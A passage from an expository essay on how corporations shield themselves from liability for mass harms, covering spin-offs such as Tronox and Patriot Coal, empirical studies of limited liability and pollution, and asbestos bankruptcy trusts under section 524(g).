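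The parent, Union Carbide, paid far more than it would have lost by abandoning its Indian shares, but the settlement was less than a sixth of the claim. About 570,000 people eventually received compensation, an average of a little over $800 each before interest. The corporate boundary was only one reason the settlement was low. The victims were poor and their injuries were badly documented, and the Supreme Court of India defended the settlement by arguing that they needed relief urgently after four years of litigation. But doubt about the parent's liability also gave it a reason to hold out, and each year of delay made a modest offer harder to refuse. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected the government's request for more money.

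### Patriot Coal

A parent with a thin subsidiary still risks veil piercing. In a spin-off, the parent gives the subsidiary's shares to its own shareholders or sells them to the public. If the weaker company later fails, shareholders who own both lose their investment in it but keep their shares in the other.

Peabody Energy, the largest coal company in the United States, spun off Patriot Coal in 2007. ProPublica's *Health Care at Risk for 12,000 Retired Coal Miners and Their Families* reports that Patriot received 13 per cent of Peabody's coal reserves and 40 per cent of its health-care liabilities, which covered 8,400 former employees and dependants. The miners' union put Patriot's share of the assets at 16 per cent, according to World Coal's *Court approval for Patriot Coal reorganisation*. The liabilities were mostly debts under union contracts rather than damages for accidents, but a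 spin-off transfers both in the same way.

Patriot went bankrupt in July 2012. The bankruptcy judge, Kathy Surratt-States, asked in her opinion whether Peabody had created Patriot to fail and answered "Maybe not. Maybe." But she let Patriot shed more than $1.5 billion of retiree obligations, reasoning that the union bore some responsibility because it had demanded benefits no employer could fund forever. After protests and further legal pressure from the union, Peabody agreed to put $310 million into a fund for the retirees. The fund was to receive $400 million in total, while the companies expected the benefits to cost $1.45 billion.

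Patriot and its creditors had asked for power to investigate the spin-off, which they said had rid Peabody of $600 million in liabilities, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute's *Patriot Coal Creditors Seek to Probe Peabody over Spinoff*. The settlement came before any trial of that claim. Peabody's one clear defeat was over its agreement, made when it spun off Patriot, to keep funding one group of retirees. An appeal panel held it to that agreement, as Patriot's lawyers Davis Polk reported.

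Patriot failed again in 2015, and Peabody asked the court to excuse it from the last $145 million of its payments. Peabody filed for bankruptcy in 2016. The next year Congress guaranteed the retirees' health care, largely at taxpayers' expense.

Peabody had a reasonable defence. The coal industry was fairly strong in 2007, and Patriot and many other coal companies later failed because of cheap natural gas, new environmental rules and shrinking Appalachian reserves. A spin-off can leave a company too weak to survive a bad decade even if no one can prove that it was insolvent on its first day.

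### Tronox

Kerr-McGee, an Oklahoma oil company, had mined uranium, treated wood with creosote and made an ingredient of rocket fuel. By 2005 it had left those businesses but was spending more than $160 million a year on cleaning up after them. It had settled about 15,000 injury claims over creosote, a possible carcinogen, and another 9,450 were pending. Oil and gas made an operating profit of about $1.8 billion that year, while its only other remaining business, making white pigment, earned $106 million.

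*In re Tronox Incorporated*, a ruling by bankruptcy judge Gropper (2013), traces how a corporate group separated its oil and gas business from its liabilities. At the end of 2002, the group moved its oil and gas subsidiaries to a new holding company. The old company kept the pigment business and the liabilities of every business the group had closed. In 2005 the group signed the agreements that completed the split and backdated them to 2002. The old company, by then called Tronox, borrowed $550 million and raised about $225 million by selling shares to the public. It gave almost all the cash to its parent and kept $40 million.

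The parent also gave Tronox $442 million of pension obligations. In return it promised to reimburse up to $100 million of clean-up costs, on terms so restrictive that Tronox had received less than $5 million by March 2009. In March 2006 the parent distributed its remaining Tronox shares to its own shareholders. A few months later Anadarko, a larger oil company, bought the parent for $18 billion. Tronox filed for bankruptcy in January 2009.

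Before choosing a spin-off, Kerr-McGee offered the pigment business for sale. Ineos, a chemical company, indicated that it would bid $1.2 billion for the business without the old liabilities and $300 million with them. It dropped out when Kerr-McGee insisted that any buyer take all the liabilities.

### Why the Tronox money came back

Kerr-McGee argued that investors undervalued it because few analysts understood both oil and pigment. Gropper accepted that there were sound business reasons for separating the two. But none of Kerr-McGee's 28 witnesses explained why the separation required the pigment business to take on 85 years of liabilities from the company's other operations.

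The company's own papers were damaging. Its investment bank, Lehman Brothers, advised in January 2001 that a spin-off could isolate the oil business from the old environmental liabilities. In 2005 the finance chief told Lehman to delete from a board presentation the warning that isolating the liabilities this way would be "Complicated under bankruptcy scenario". A Lehman banker more than once drew the pigment business as a flower with a weed strangling it.

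Kerr-McGee had also given inconsistent accounts of the 2002 transfer. Holders of about $2 billion of its bonds had contracts that allowed the transfer only if it covered substantially all the company's assets and the recipient took over the bonds. To meet those terms, Kerr-McGee said it had transferred substantially all its assets, but at trial it argued that what it left behind was worth more than $1 billion. The company that received the oil assets took over the bond debt, while the creosote claimants, who had no such contracts, were left with claims against Tronox.

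Under fraudulent-transfer law, an intention to hinder or delay creditors is enough, even if the debtor acts openly, so the plaintiffs did not have to prove deceit. The prospectus for Tronox's shares had disclosed that the company was taking the liabilities. Gropper also found that Tronox had received too little in return and was insolvent. He put its liabilities at $2.073 billion when the shares went on sale, more than either side's valuation of its assets, according to *Bankruptcy Court Rules that Spinoff Was a Fraudulent Transfer* (2013), a memo by the law firm Cleary Gottlieb. He gave no weight to an outside adviser's opinion that Tronox was solvent, because the adviser had relied on the company's own estimates of the liabilities.

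Time was the most serious obstacle. Courts can undo only transfers made within a fixed period, and counting back from the bankruptcy in January 2009 gives these results:

| Time limit | Reaches back to | Main steps covered |
|---|---|---|
| Two years, under the Bankruptcy Code | January 2007 | None |
| Four years, under Oklahoma law | January 2005 | The 2005 agreements, borrowing and share sale, and the 2006 spin-off |
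| Six years, for the federal government's claims | January 2003 | The same steps, missing the 2002 transfer by less than two weeks |

The Bankruptcy Code lets a bankrupt company use the longer state time limit. Kerr-McGee argued that the real loss to creditors happened in 2002, which was too early even under that limit. Gropper treated everything from 2002 to 2006 as a single scheme, so the time limit had not started to run in 2002. He noted that the group had paid the old claims out of common funds until late 2005, so creditors had lost nothing before then. Under Kerr-McGee's argument, a company could move its assets, keep paying its bills for four years and then abandon its remaining creditors without risk. The federal government could also point to an agreement, which Kerr-McGee had signed days before the final spin-off, to pause the time limit on the government's claims.

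If Tronox had survived until April 2010, the four-year limit would have expired even if counted from the last step, and the private claimants would have had to rely on the federal government's longer limit. Patriot lasted more than four years after Peabody spun it off, so a limit like Oklahoma's would have caused the same problem there.

The damages Kerr-McGee owed could vary by about $9 billion, depending on how much it could recover as a creditor of Tronox. Gropper put the net value taken out of Tronox at $14.46 billion, but the Bankruptcy Code lets a party that has to return property claim for it as a creditor. After allowing for $4 billion of old liabilities, Kerr-McGee's claim would be $10.46 billion. If creditors collected 89 cents on the dollar, as the bankruptcy plan had estimated, Kerr-McGee would get $9.31 billion back and owe a net $5.15 billion. But a claim that large might dilute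 the payout to 2.8 cents on the dollar, and then Kerr-McGee would owe $14.17 billion.

The parties settled for $5.15 billion before he decided. District judge Forrest approved the deal in *In re Tronox Incorporated* (2014), noting that the defendants had argued for no more than about $850 million and the plaintiffs for over $20 billion. About 88 per cent of the net proceeds went to environmental claims and 12 per cent, or roughly $600 million, to people with injury claims. The environmental share included about $985 million for some 50 abandoned uranium mines in and around the Navajo Nation, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Announces $5.15 Billion Settlement of Litigation Against Subsidiaries of Anadarko*.

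The result surprised observers. The Lincoln Daily News reported that analysts had expected a settlement of around $2.5 billion, that Anadarko had set aside only about $525 million, and that fraudulent-transfer cases of this size are uncommon. The plaintiffs had revealing documents, a defendant with billions of dollars and the federal government on their side through a 34-day trial, a combination few groups of injured people have.

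### Old wells and weak buyers

A company can also sell a hazard outright. Suppose an ageing gas well will earn $50,000 over its remaining life and then cost $75,000 to plug. An owner who expects to pay for the plugging would be $25,000 better off without the well. A buyer who expects to be bankrupt by then counts only the $50,000 in earnings. The owner and buyer can agree on almost any low price, and the owner might even pay the buyer to take the well. Some of these sales are good for everyone, because a small specialist can often run old wells more cheaply than a large company, and nobody can tell from the price alone which kind of sale it is.

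In 2016 the Canadian producer Perpetual Energy sold a subsidiary holding old gas wells in Alberta for a nominal sum. The buyer renamed it Sequoia Resources, and it went bankrupt in 2018. The bankruptcy trustee sued Perpetual for about C$217 million, arguing that the clean-up obligations far exceeded the value of the wells. A judge dismissed most of the claim, an appeal court revived it, and in 2024 Perpetual settled for C$30 million.

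Companies gain less from selling a hazard where the law keeps them responsible for it after the sale. Apache sold its shallow-water business in the Gulf of Mexico to Fieldwood Energy for $3.75 billion in 2013, and Fieldwood went bankrupt in 2018 and again in 2020. Under US offshore rules, a former leaseholder remains liable for the wells and platforms it once held if later owners cannot pay. In 2021 Apache recorded a liability of about $1.2 billion for dismantling what it had sold. Onshore, many states release the seller once they approve the transfer and rely on whatever bond the new owner has posted.

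## Statistical studies of whether limited liability increases harm

Cases like Kerr-McGee's show that some companies arrange their affairs to avoid paying damages, but not how many do so or whether those companies then cause more harm. Economists have tried to measure both, mostly by comparing firms before and after a change in the law.

### Small companies in hazardous industries

A worker who breathes in a carcinogen may fall ill decades later, after a small employer has closed. Large companies therefore have a reason to hand work with slow-acting hazards to small ones. Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this effect using a regression of small-firm entry into the US economy between 1967 and 1980. They linked a change in liability rules in the early 1970s to the rate at which small corporations entered risky sectors. *Liability and organizational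 choice* quotes their estimate that the wish to evade liability had raised the number of small corporations in the economy by roughly 20 per cent.

That is a lot to attribute to one motive, because most small companies are shops, restaurants and offices that do no hazardous work. The federal government also set up its workplace-safety and environmental agencies at the start of the 1970s, and small firms may have found it easier to escape inspection. Manufacturers may have bought more parts from outside suppliers simply because it was cheaper. Either trend could have been strongest in hazardous industries. A count of small corporations also doesn't distinguish new businesses from those that large companies split off.

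Evidence from state pollution laws raises further doubt about the 20 per cent figure. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* compares unintended pollution releases across states and years as states adopted strict liability for polluters. Strict liability made releases rarer and less severe, but only in models that allowed for the possibility that states with many spills may be more likely to pass strict laws. The effect varied with firm size. Small firms, partly sheltered from liability, may have specialised in riskier processes, but their number had not necessarily grown. Risk can therefore shift to firms that cannot pay for the harm they cause, even without a large increase in new companies.

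### Oil shipping after the Exxon Valdez

In 1989 the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled 11 million gallons of crude oil off Alaska. The spill led to the Oil Pollution Act of 1990, and some oil companies announced cutbacks in response, as described earlier. Many states also allowed unlimited liability for the first time. Tanker owners warned that well-funded carriers would leave American waters to single-ship companies with few assets.

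Brooks tested the prediction in *Liability and organizational choice*, using data from the US Army Corps of Engineers and the Coast Guard. Contrary to the prediction, the major oil companies were carrying more crude in US waters than before the spill, both in total and as a share of shipments.

Brooks explains this by the risk that a court will make the oil company pay for its contractor's accident. In his numerical example, an accident does 1,000 of harm and the contractor has only 500. If the oil company never has to cover the rest, the two firms together expect to make 86 by contracting out, compared with 79 if the company ships the oil itself and takes more care. Contracting out stops being worthwhile once the chance of having to cover the rest reaches 70 per cent. If the harm doubles to 2,000, that threshold falls to about 57 per cent, because the contractor's carelessness could now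 cost the oil company more. So heavier liability can lead a company to keep dangerous work in-house, provided courts are fairly likely to make it pay for a contractor's accidents.

The study's main weakness is that it follows one industry through one upheaval, with no similar industry for comparison. The 1990 law also began a move to double-hulled tankers, which poorer operators may have struggled to afford. After the Exxon Valdez, an oil company that hired a cheap carrier risked its reputation as well as its money. The figures do show that heavier liability need not drive large firms out of a dangerous business.

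Pommey (2026), in *Optimal Structure of Penalties with Judgment-Proof Injurers*, shows theoretically that if a contractor may be unable to pay its share of a fine, shifting any of the fine from the hiring company to the contractor reduces the effort put into preventing accidents. A regulator that wants to minimize accidents should therefore fine only the hiring company, at least when that company has most of the bargaining power. Pommey still relies on Ringleb and Wiggins (1990) for evidence that large firms leave risky work to small ones.

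### LoPucki, White and the balance sheets

In *The Death of Liability*, LoPucki made the much broader prediction that the liability system would eventually be unable to collect from US businesses in general, because they were learning to separate their assets from their risks. *Corporate judgment proofing*, by White, repeats his metaphor of companies playing poker without putting chips in the pot. In LoPucki's account, secured credit had become easy to grant, foreign havens would hold assets out of reach, and companies could use securitisation, which means selling assets such as customers' unpaid bills to a separate entity that raises money from investors.

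White replied to LoPucki in 1998 with evidence from company balance sheets. If LoPucki was right, companies should have been holding fewer and fewer assets that victims could claim. According to Schwarcz's *The Inherent Irrationality of Judgment Proofing*, White argued that the data showed no sign of companies using judgment-proofing techniques more.

LoPucki replied that these balance sheets could not settle the question, because a corporate group normally publishes one set of accounts for the parent and its subsidiaries. The chemical group in the earlier example would report the same $10 billion whether the parent owned the plant directly or through a $50 million subsidiary. But the victims of a $1 billion leak could collect 20 times as much if the parent owned the plant directly.

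Schwarcz sided with White and thought the existing constraints on judgment-proofing were adequate. His defence is partly sound. A company that sells its customers' unpaid bills at a fair price receives cash, which victims can still claim until the company pays it out to its owners. Securitisation also has ordinary business uses, so its growth would not prove that companies were trying to avoid paying victims.

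White's evidence and the oil figures both suggest that large companies rarely strip a whole group of its assets. A large firm needs visible wealth to borrow cheaply and reassure customers. But it can still protect most of that wealth by holding each hazard in its own subsidiary. Akey and Appel (2020), in *The Limits of Limited Liability*, cite a count of more than 50,000 US subsidiaries among the 1,500 or so companies in a broad share index, an average of over 30 each. Whatever their purpose, these subsidiaries limit the parent's liability. How much victims can recover depends on how much money the subsidiary with the hazard holds, and group accounts do not reveal this.

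### Toxic waste after Bestfoods

The most detailed test of whether protection makes companies more dangerous uses the *Bestfoods* ruling of 1998. Superfund, the federal law on cleaning up toxic sites, makes a site's "owners or operators" pay, and appeals courts had disagreed about when a parent company counted as the operator of its subsidiary's plant. Courts in some regions required only that the parent had the power to control the subsidiary, or that it actually did so. Courts in other regions required the claimant to pierce the veil. The Supreme Court rejected the broad tests and required proof that the parent had operated the plant itself. Parents therefore gained protection in the regions that had used the broad tests, where about half of the plants in the data were located.

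Akey and Appel compared those plants with plants in the other regions from 1994 to 2003. Their data came from the toxic-release reports that plants must file with the Environmental Protection Agency, and covered 6,953 parent companies with an average of 2.8 plants each. They focused on waste released into the ground, the main target of Superfund clean-ups. Their models with the most controls compared plants with the same parent and plants releasing the same chemical in the same year, so a parent's financial troubles or a national ban on a chemical should not have distorted the result.

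Over the five years after the ruling, ground pollution rose by about 5 to 9 per cent at plants whose parent companies had gained protection, relative to other plants. Among plants with publicly traded parents, the rise was about 17 per cent. Akey and Appel measured pollution as the logarithm of one plus the pounds released and divided the change in that logarithm by its average value, so these figures are not percentage changes in pounds.

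Several checks support the view that liability caused the difference:

- The two groups followed similar paths before the ruling.
- Plants without a parent company, which had nothing to gain from the ruling, showed no increase.
- Air and water pollution, which Superfund clean-ups seldom cover, did not clearly change.
- The result survived when Akey and Appel compared only neighbouring states on either side of the legal divide.

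The extra pollution seems to have come from spending less on prevention, as Shavell's model predicts. Plants became 15 to 17 per cent less likely to report changes to their production process that would reduce waste, such as modified equipment. Output and employment did not measurably rise.

The increase came mainly from subsidiaries with poor payment records. It was also larger where the parent was closer to financial distress or had already disclosed a clean-up. Akey and Appel urge caution about these breakdowns because, within each group of firms, the newly protected plants differed from the comparison plants in several ways. After the ruling, subsidiaries also became about one percentage point more likely to have a high-risk credit score, from an average of 4.3 per cent, possibly because parents were leaving less money in them.

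Investors seem to have valued the protection. In the days after the Supreme Court heard arguments in the case, shares in the parent companies with the most plants in the affected regions gained roughly 1 per cent relative to those of other parents. They did not rise further when the Court announced its decision, which is consistent with investors having already inferred the ruling from the hearing.

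The study covers thousands of plants, but it has far fewer independent comparisons because the law varied only between 11 judicial regions. Akey and Appel dropped each region in turn and the result held. *Bestfoods* also changed the law in the comparison regions. Courts there had required veil piercing to hold a parent liable, but after 1998 they could also hold it liable for running a plant itself. Some of the 5 to 9 per cent gap may therefore come from plants in those regions becoming cleaner. That would still be an effect of liability, but the figure would then overstate how much dirtier the newly protected plants became.

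### A different statistical model

The most serious challenge concerns the logarithm. In *Count (and Count-Like) Data in Finance*, Cohn, Liu and Wardlaw (2022) reanalysed Akey and Appel's data using the simplest version of the original analysis, which controls only for the plant and the year. They showed that the sign of the result depends on the statistical model.

| Model | Observations | Estimated effect | Standard error |
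|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of one plus pounds, as published | 501,259 | +0.047 | 0.014 |
| Same model, leaving out plants that never polluted the ground | 182,454 | +0.118 | 0.046 |
| Logarithm of pounds, positive amounts only | 61,510 | +0.119 | 0.078 |
| Poisson regression | 182,454 | –0.050 | 0.138 |

Poisson regression models the average number of pounds, so the biggest polluters count for more, while the logarithm gives much more weight to small amounts. Suppose one plant releases 100 pounds and another releases none, and a year later each releases 45. Total pollution falls by a tenth, but the average of the published logarithmic measure rises from 2.3 to 3.8. Cohn and colleagues attribute the change of sign in the *Bestfoods* result mainly to this kind of problem, in which the spread of emissions changes along with their level.

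The Poisson estimate has too large a standard error to show that pollution fell. The data fit anything from a fall of about 27 per cent to a rise of about 25 per cent, a range that easily includes Akey and Appel's figure. Poisson is also not always the better choice. Capponi and Qu (2025), in *Handling Sparse Non-negative Data in Finance*, find that the best model varies a great deal between datasets when many values are zero and the rest are very uneven, as in the ground pollution data. They tested their method on other financial data, including patents and company defaults, so the effect of *Bestfoods* on pollution is still uncertain.

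The evidence for the drop in prevention is stronger. Akey and Appel recorded only whether each plant had made such a change for each chemical, so the objection to the logarithm does not apply. It also does not apply to their finding that plants with publicly traded parents became about 3 percentage points more likely to release a given chemical into the ground at all. It is reasonable to conclude that parents with more protection spent less on prevention and that more of their plants polluted the ground, but it is unknown whether the total weight of waste increased.

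### Clean-up duties that survive bankruptcy

A later ruling reduced companies' protection. The government wanted Apex Oil, which had gone through bankruptcy, to clean up a contaminated site. According to the Department of Justice's *Brief for the United States in Opposition*, the dispute was whether a court order to clean up a dangerous site is a "claim" that bankruptcy can wipe out. A trial court held in 2008 that it is not, and the Seventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Illinois, Indiana and Wisconsin, agreed in 2009. After that, a polluter could go through bankruptcy and still have to pay for the clean-up, which left less for its lenders.

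Ohlrogge used the ruling as a natural experiment, studying the 55 firms within the Seventh Circuit, in a 2024 paper listed in the Plausibly Exogenous newsletter entry *Public Externality* (2025). *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) extends the test to more than 700 public companies across the country. It separates plants that had released a lot of the chemicals covered by the ruling from plants that had not, and firms close to bankruptcy from healthier ones. If the ruling mattered, the change should appear at the high-release plants of firms close to bankruptcy.

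*Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* found that bond prices fell, loans became more expensive and pollution declined among firms near bankruptcy that released the covered chemicals. Lenders probably pressed these firms to pollute less because they now stood to lose money if a borrower left contamination behind. The earlier model of putting victims ahead of banks predicted that borrowers would take less care when the bank could not see what they were doing. These results suggest that lenders can often see enough to insist on safety.

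The drawback of the larger sample is that the ruling binds courts only in the Seventh Circuit. Starks raised this objection at a conference and asked for evidence that courts in the rest of the country had followed the ruling. If they had not, lenders elsewhere had less reason to react, and something else may explain part of the change, most obviously the 2008 financial crisis, which cut production at weak firms. A general slump should have affected weak firms whatever chemicals they released, so the comparison deals with much of this problem, unless the covered chemicals came mainly from the industries that the crisis hit hardest.

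### From routine pollution to rare disasters

Pollution is easier to study than disasters because thousands of plants report it every year. Akey and Appel's sample had about 19,500 plants. If each had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a catastrophic accident each year, there would be, on average, about one such accident among them in five years. If weaker liability doubled the risk at half the plants, the average would rise to about 1.5. No statistical test could reliably detect that difference, so any conclusion about catastrophes has to be inferred from how firms behave in more ordinary cases.

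The finding about prevention is the most relevant because equipment that prevents a disaster, like equipment that reduces waste, costs money at once and may not pay off for decades. A company with less to lose therefore has a similar reason to put off buying it. But managers know that their plant is producing waste, while they may ignore a 1 in 100,000 risk of disaster, in which case changing the liability rule would make little difference to their behaviour.

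Superfund clean-ups also cost less than a large catastrophe would. The average was $43 million, according to a figure that Akey and Appel cite. Many parents could pay that, so making them liable for a subsidiary's site gives them a strong reason to prevent the damage. If the harm exceeds everything the parent owns, making it liable still strengthens its reason to prevent the harm, but only up to the value of the parent. The effects on pollution were strongest among subsidiaries that already struggled to pay their bills, and a large enough catastrophe would put even a wealthy parent in much the same position.

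## Asbestos bankruptcies and the trusts that pay the claims

Asbestos put dozens of real companies in that position, some of them large. Manufacturers used this fire-resistant mineral in insulation, roofing, floor tiles and car brakes, and US consumption peaked in 1973. Between 27 million and 100 million Americans came into contact with it, according to estimates in *Asbestos Injury Compensation* (2011), a report by Congress's audit agency, the GAO. The illnesses it causes usually take decades to appear. The worst is mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, chest or abdomen that typically kills within two years of diagnosis. A company that sold asbestos in 1973 could therefore expect new lawsuits well into the next century but could not know how many.

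### Johns-Manville

Johns-Manville once had roughly 30 per cent of the American asbestos market, and it was still a large operating company when it filed for Chapter 11 on 26 August 1982. Thousands of people had already sued, but the cost of future claims was the greater threat. In 1983 the researcher Alexander Walker published a forecast that put the likely number of these claims at 45,000 between 1982 and 2009, with a possible range of 30,000 to 120,000.

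An ordinary Chapter 11 plan deals poorly with people who are not ill yet, because they have nothing to claim and no vote. Manville's plan created a trust to take over all present and future asbestos injury claims against the company, which kept operating. The Los Angeles Times' *The Nation* (1988) listed what the trust would get: $615 million from insurers, $200 million in cash and a note, 24 million new shares, 24 yearly payments of $75 million starting in 1991, and up to 20 per cent of the company's net earnings. In Senate testimony, Austern (2002) valued what the trust received in 1988 at $2.05 billion. Much of that value depended on Manville staying in business, so the victims now had a financial interest in the company's success.

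The trust ran short of money almost at once. In 1986 the plan's promoters had told creditors to expect 83,000 to 100,000 claims over the trust's life, and full payment. More than 100,000 claims arrived in the first year. In 1990 a court found that the trust could not pay everyone and stopped nearly all payments until 1995, except to people in urgent medical or financial need. The trust then paid 10 per cent of each claim's value, which it cut to 5 per cent in 2001. Lederer (2005), the trust's finance chief, reported in *Recent Developments in Assessing Future Asbestos Claims Under the FAIR Act* that by September 2005 the trust had received over 690,000 claims, paid out $3.4 billion and had about $1.7 billion left.

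Forecasters predicted cancer claims much more accurately than claims for milder illness. The number of cancers depends on how much asbestos people breathed in, which experts can estimate. Whether someone with slight scarring of the lungs files a claim depends more on law firms, screening programmes and the trust's own rules. Walker had warned that the total could pass 600,000 if large numbers of people with minimal changes on their X-rays filed claims, and about 573,000 non-cancer claims were filed. By 2001 the trust's consultants were offering eight forecasts of further claims up to 2049, ranging from 748,000 to 2,685,000.

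A formula fixed what the company owed the trust, so claimants bore most of the cost of the error. In 1989 a claimant could settle for the full value of their claim. Someone with the same disease could get only a tenth of that value in 1996 and a twentieth in 2002.

### What section 524(g) requires

In 1994 Congress added a version of the Manville arrangement to bankruptcy law, for asbestos only. *Title 11—Bankruptcy § 524* of the U.S. Code sets the terms on which a court may send all of a company's asbestos claims to a trust.

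The company must already be a defendant in asbestos cases, and the trust must take over its liabilities. The company must fund the trust at least partly with its own securities and a commitment to make future payments. The trust must own a majority of the voting shares in the company, its parent or a bankrupt subsidiary, or have the right to acquire that majority if specified events occur. If the plan makes a missed payment one of those events, owners who fail to pay can lose control of the business to the trust that compensates the people it injured.

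The judge must find that substantial future claims are likely, that nobody can determine their number, size or timing, and that lawsuits outside the plan would probably prevent equal treatment. The section contains no requirement that the company be insolvent, and solvent companies later took advantage of this.

Current claimants vote as a separate class, and at least 75 per cent of those voting must approve the plan, more than the usual majority. This protects claimants against a deal that many of them dislike, but it gives the sickest no special say. According to RAND's *Asbestos Litigation Costs, Compensation, and Alternatives*, people with non-cancerous injuries were bringing 90 per cent of new claims by 2002. If a class had that make-up and every vote counted equally, it could approve a plan that every cancer patient opposed.

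Future claimants cannot vote, so the court appoints a legal representative to protect them. The trust must also be set up to give reasonable assurance that it can pay similar claims in much the same way whenever they arrive, a test that Manville's first trust would have failed.

In return the court can issue a channeling injunction, which sends the claims to the trust and bars suits against the company. It can also protect companies and people who never filed for bankruptcy:

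- present and past owners and affiliates
- directors, managers and employees
- insurers
- lenders, advisers and others involved in the company's financing or restructuring.

The protection covers these parties only against claims that they are liable for the company's asbestos because of that connection. A parent that sold its own asbestos products would still be liable for those. The judge must also find the protection fair to future claimants, given what the trust receives on the protected party's behalf. Once a federal district court has issued or affirmed the order and appeals are over, no other court can revoke it.

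This finality is valuable to an insurer, which can settle its liability with a single payment, and to a buyer, who can take over the factories without inheriting decades of lawsuits. Both will pay more for that certainty, which can leave more money for victims. But it also means that other people can now trade away victims' right to sue a solvent company or a wealthy owner.

### How a trust pays

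A claimant sends the trust medical records and proof of exposure, such as a work history or a former colleague's testimony. Almost everyone chooses the quick route, in which the trust checks the claim against a list of criteria and assigns it the scheduled value for that disease. The other 2 to 3 per cent ask for an individual review, which may set a higher or lower value. The trust then multiplies the value by its payment percentage, the share it thinks it can afford to pay all present and future claimants.

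In 2001, Manville's trust cut the share of each claim's value that it paid to 5 percent. It valued mesothelioma at $200,000, so a patient received $10,000. The next year it raised the value to $350,000, and the payment rose to $17,500. The value of a lung cancer with an underlying asbestos disease rose only from $90,000 to $95,000, which added $250 to the payment. Changing the values let the trust direct more of its limited money to the people dying fastest. A claimant who disputes an offer can go to arbitration and then sue the trust, but winning in court does not increase the trust's funds.

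Few claimants depend on only one trust. A shipyard worker may have handled asbestos products from a dozen makers and can claim from each maker's trust, and can also sue companies that are still solvent.

By 2011 about 100 companies had gone bankrupt at least partly because of asbestos. The number of trusts had grown from 16 in 2000, with $4.2 billion in assets, to 60, with $36.8 billion. GAO counted about 3.3 million claims paid by the end of 2010, worth $17.5 billion, or a little over $5,000 per claim. The $17.5 billion is a low estimate because some trusts' records were missing. The median trust was then paying 25 per cent of scheduled value.

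Several large trusts now pay far lower percentages. The 2025 figures below come from Drugwatch, a consumer website, and the Celotex figure comes from the Celotex Asbestos Trust.

| Trust | Payment percentage | Date |
|---|---|---|
| DII Industries | 60% | 2025 |
| USG | 11% | 2025 |
| Armstrong World Industries | 10.8% | 2025 |
| Kaiser Aluminum | 10.6% | 2025 |
| Celotex | 7% | since June 2023 |
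| Johns-Manville | 5.1% | 2025 |
| Owens Corning and Fibreboard | 3.7–4.7% | 2025 |

A trust's payment percentage shows how far its money falls short of the claims it expects. A low percentage does not always mean a small payment, since each trust sets its own claim values. The legal scholar Brown found that roughly two-thirds of the 60 trusts had cut their percentages since 2010, and that the median had dropped to 14 per cent. He blames the design of section 524(g), which gives current claimants a veto over a trust's claim values, its criteria and how it is run.

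### The case for bankruptcy

A plan that pays 5 cents on the dollar can be defended because it keeps money for people who fall ill later. If Manville had gone on paying claims in full as they arrived, it would have run out of money early, and most of the people who fell ill in the 1990s would have received nothing. No ordinary lawsuit sets money aside for people who have no symptoms yet. A trust does, though badly when its forecast is wrong, and it can adjust the percentage of each claim it pays as it learns more. Manville's trust was still paying in 2025.

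The second attraction of trusts is equal treatment. In the courts, two pipefitters with the same tumour may get very different sums because one had a better lawyer or a more generous local jury, or sued earlier. A trust's schedule removes most of these differences.

Trusts can also reduce the cost of litigation. RAND estimated that businesses and insurers had spent more than $70 billion on asbestos claims by the end of 2002. Claimants received 42 cents of each dollar, defence costs took 31, and the claimants' own lawyers and related expenses took 27. If a trust eliminated the defence costs and the claimants' lawyers still took the same share of what was left, victims would keep about 61 cents. The real saving is smaller, because trusts have to pay staff and a large bankruptcy employs many expensive lawyers.

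*In Defense of Chapter 11 for Mass Torts* (Casey and Macey, 2023) is the best-known academic defence. Casey and Macey accept that companies can abuse the process, and they discuss remedies within bankruptcy, such as paying tort claimants ahead of other creditors or letting claimants propose their own plan. Letting claimants propose a plan would matter a good deal, because at first only the debtor can do so. In *Bankruptcy by Another Name* (2024), they argue that any system designed from scratch for mass torts would end up copying bankruptcy's core features. This argument is persuasive where the money really is limited.

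### The case against

Critics object most strongly to bankruptcy when there is enough money to pay the claims. *Bankruptcy v. Multidistrict Litigation for Mass Torts* sets out their argument. Federal courts usually handle mass torts through multidistrict litigation, which brings similar lawsuits before one judge for pretrial proceedings but keeps each claimant's case separate. Some companies that can pay their bills have come to see bankruptcy as a way out when that litigation goes badly for them. Victims bound by a bankruptcy plan against their will lose the chance to take their cases to a jury, and that loss is hard to justify when there is enough money to pay everyone.

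A trial can also bring out what managers knew. The first successful asbestos suits produced evidence that manufacturers had known of the dangers and concealed them. A trust that pays claims from a schedule reviews work histories and X-rays, and has no reason to investigate who was to blame.

Critics also worry about the bargaining. The law professor Parikh describes what he calls "victim balkanization", in which a debtor sets current victims against future ones to get a settlement. Suppose a trust has $1 billion, current claims are worth $2 billion and future claims will be worth $3 billion. Ignoring investment returns, everyone should get 20 per cent. If the parties assume that future claims will come to only $2 billion, the trust starts by paying 25 per cent. Current claimants collect $500 million, and the remaining $500 million covers less than 17 per cent of future claims. The company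 also gains, because a lower forecast makes its contribution look adequate. The only person in the negotiations with a duty to resist a low forecast is the representative of future claimants, who do not yet know they will have claims.

That doesn't prove that anyone rigged the Manville forecast, and Walker's was an honest attempt at a hard problem. But two-thirds of trusts cut their payments, which is probably too many to explain by bad luck alone.

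### Garlock and the price of a claim

How much a company must put into its trust depends on what the claims against it are worth, and estimates can differ widely. In the bankruptcy of the chemicals company W. R. Grace, the company's experts estimated its asbestos liability at $468 million, while a rival estimate ran as high as $7.4 billion.

Garlock Sealing Technologies made gaskets that contained asbestos and filed for Chapter 11 in June 2010. It estimated present and future mesothelioma claims at about $125 million. The committee for current claimants and the representative for future ones estimated them at $1 billion to $1.3 billion, according to *In re Garlock Sealing Technologies*, an account of the ruling by the law firm Hughes Hubbard.

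The claimants' experts estimated Garlock's liability from what it had paid to settle similar cases, the method most courts had used. Garlock's experts estimated what it would owe if courts decided the claims on their merits. A company that would spend $200,000 defending a case may sensibly pay $100,000 to end it, even if it expects to win, so past settlements can overstate legal liability. But settlements are what victims received before the bankruptcy, and ignoring them gives the debtor a discount it could not have obtained outside bankruptcy.

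In January 2014 Judge George Hodges accepted Garlock's figure. His *Garlock Estimation Order* (2014) rejected the settlement history because the cost of defence had inflated it and because of "the impropriety of some law firms". He had let Garlock examine 15 settled cases in full, and found that in each the claimants' side had withheld evidence of exposure to other companies' products.

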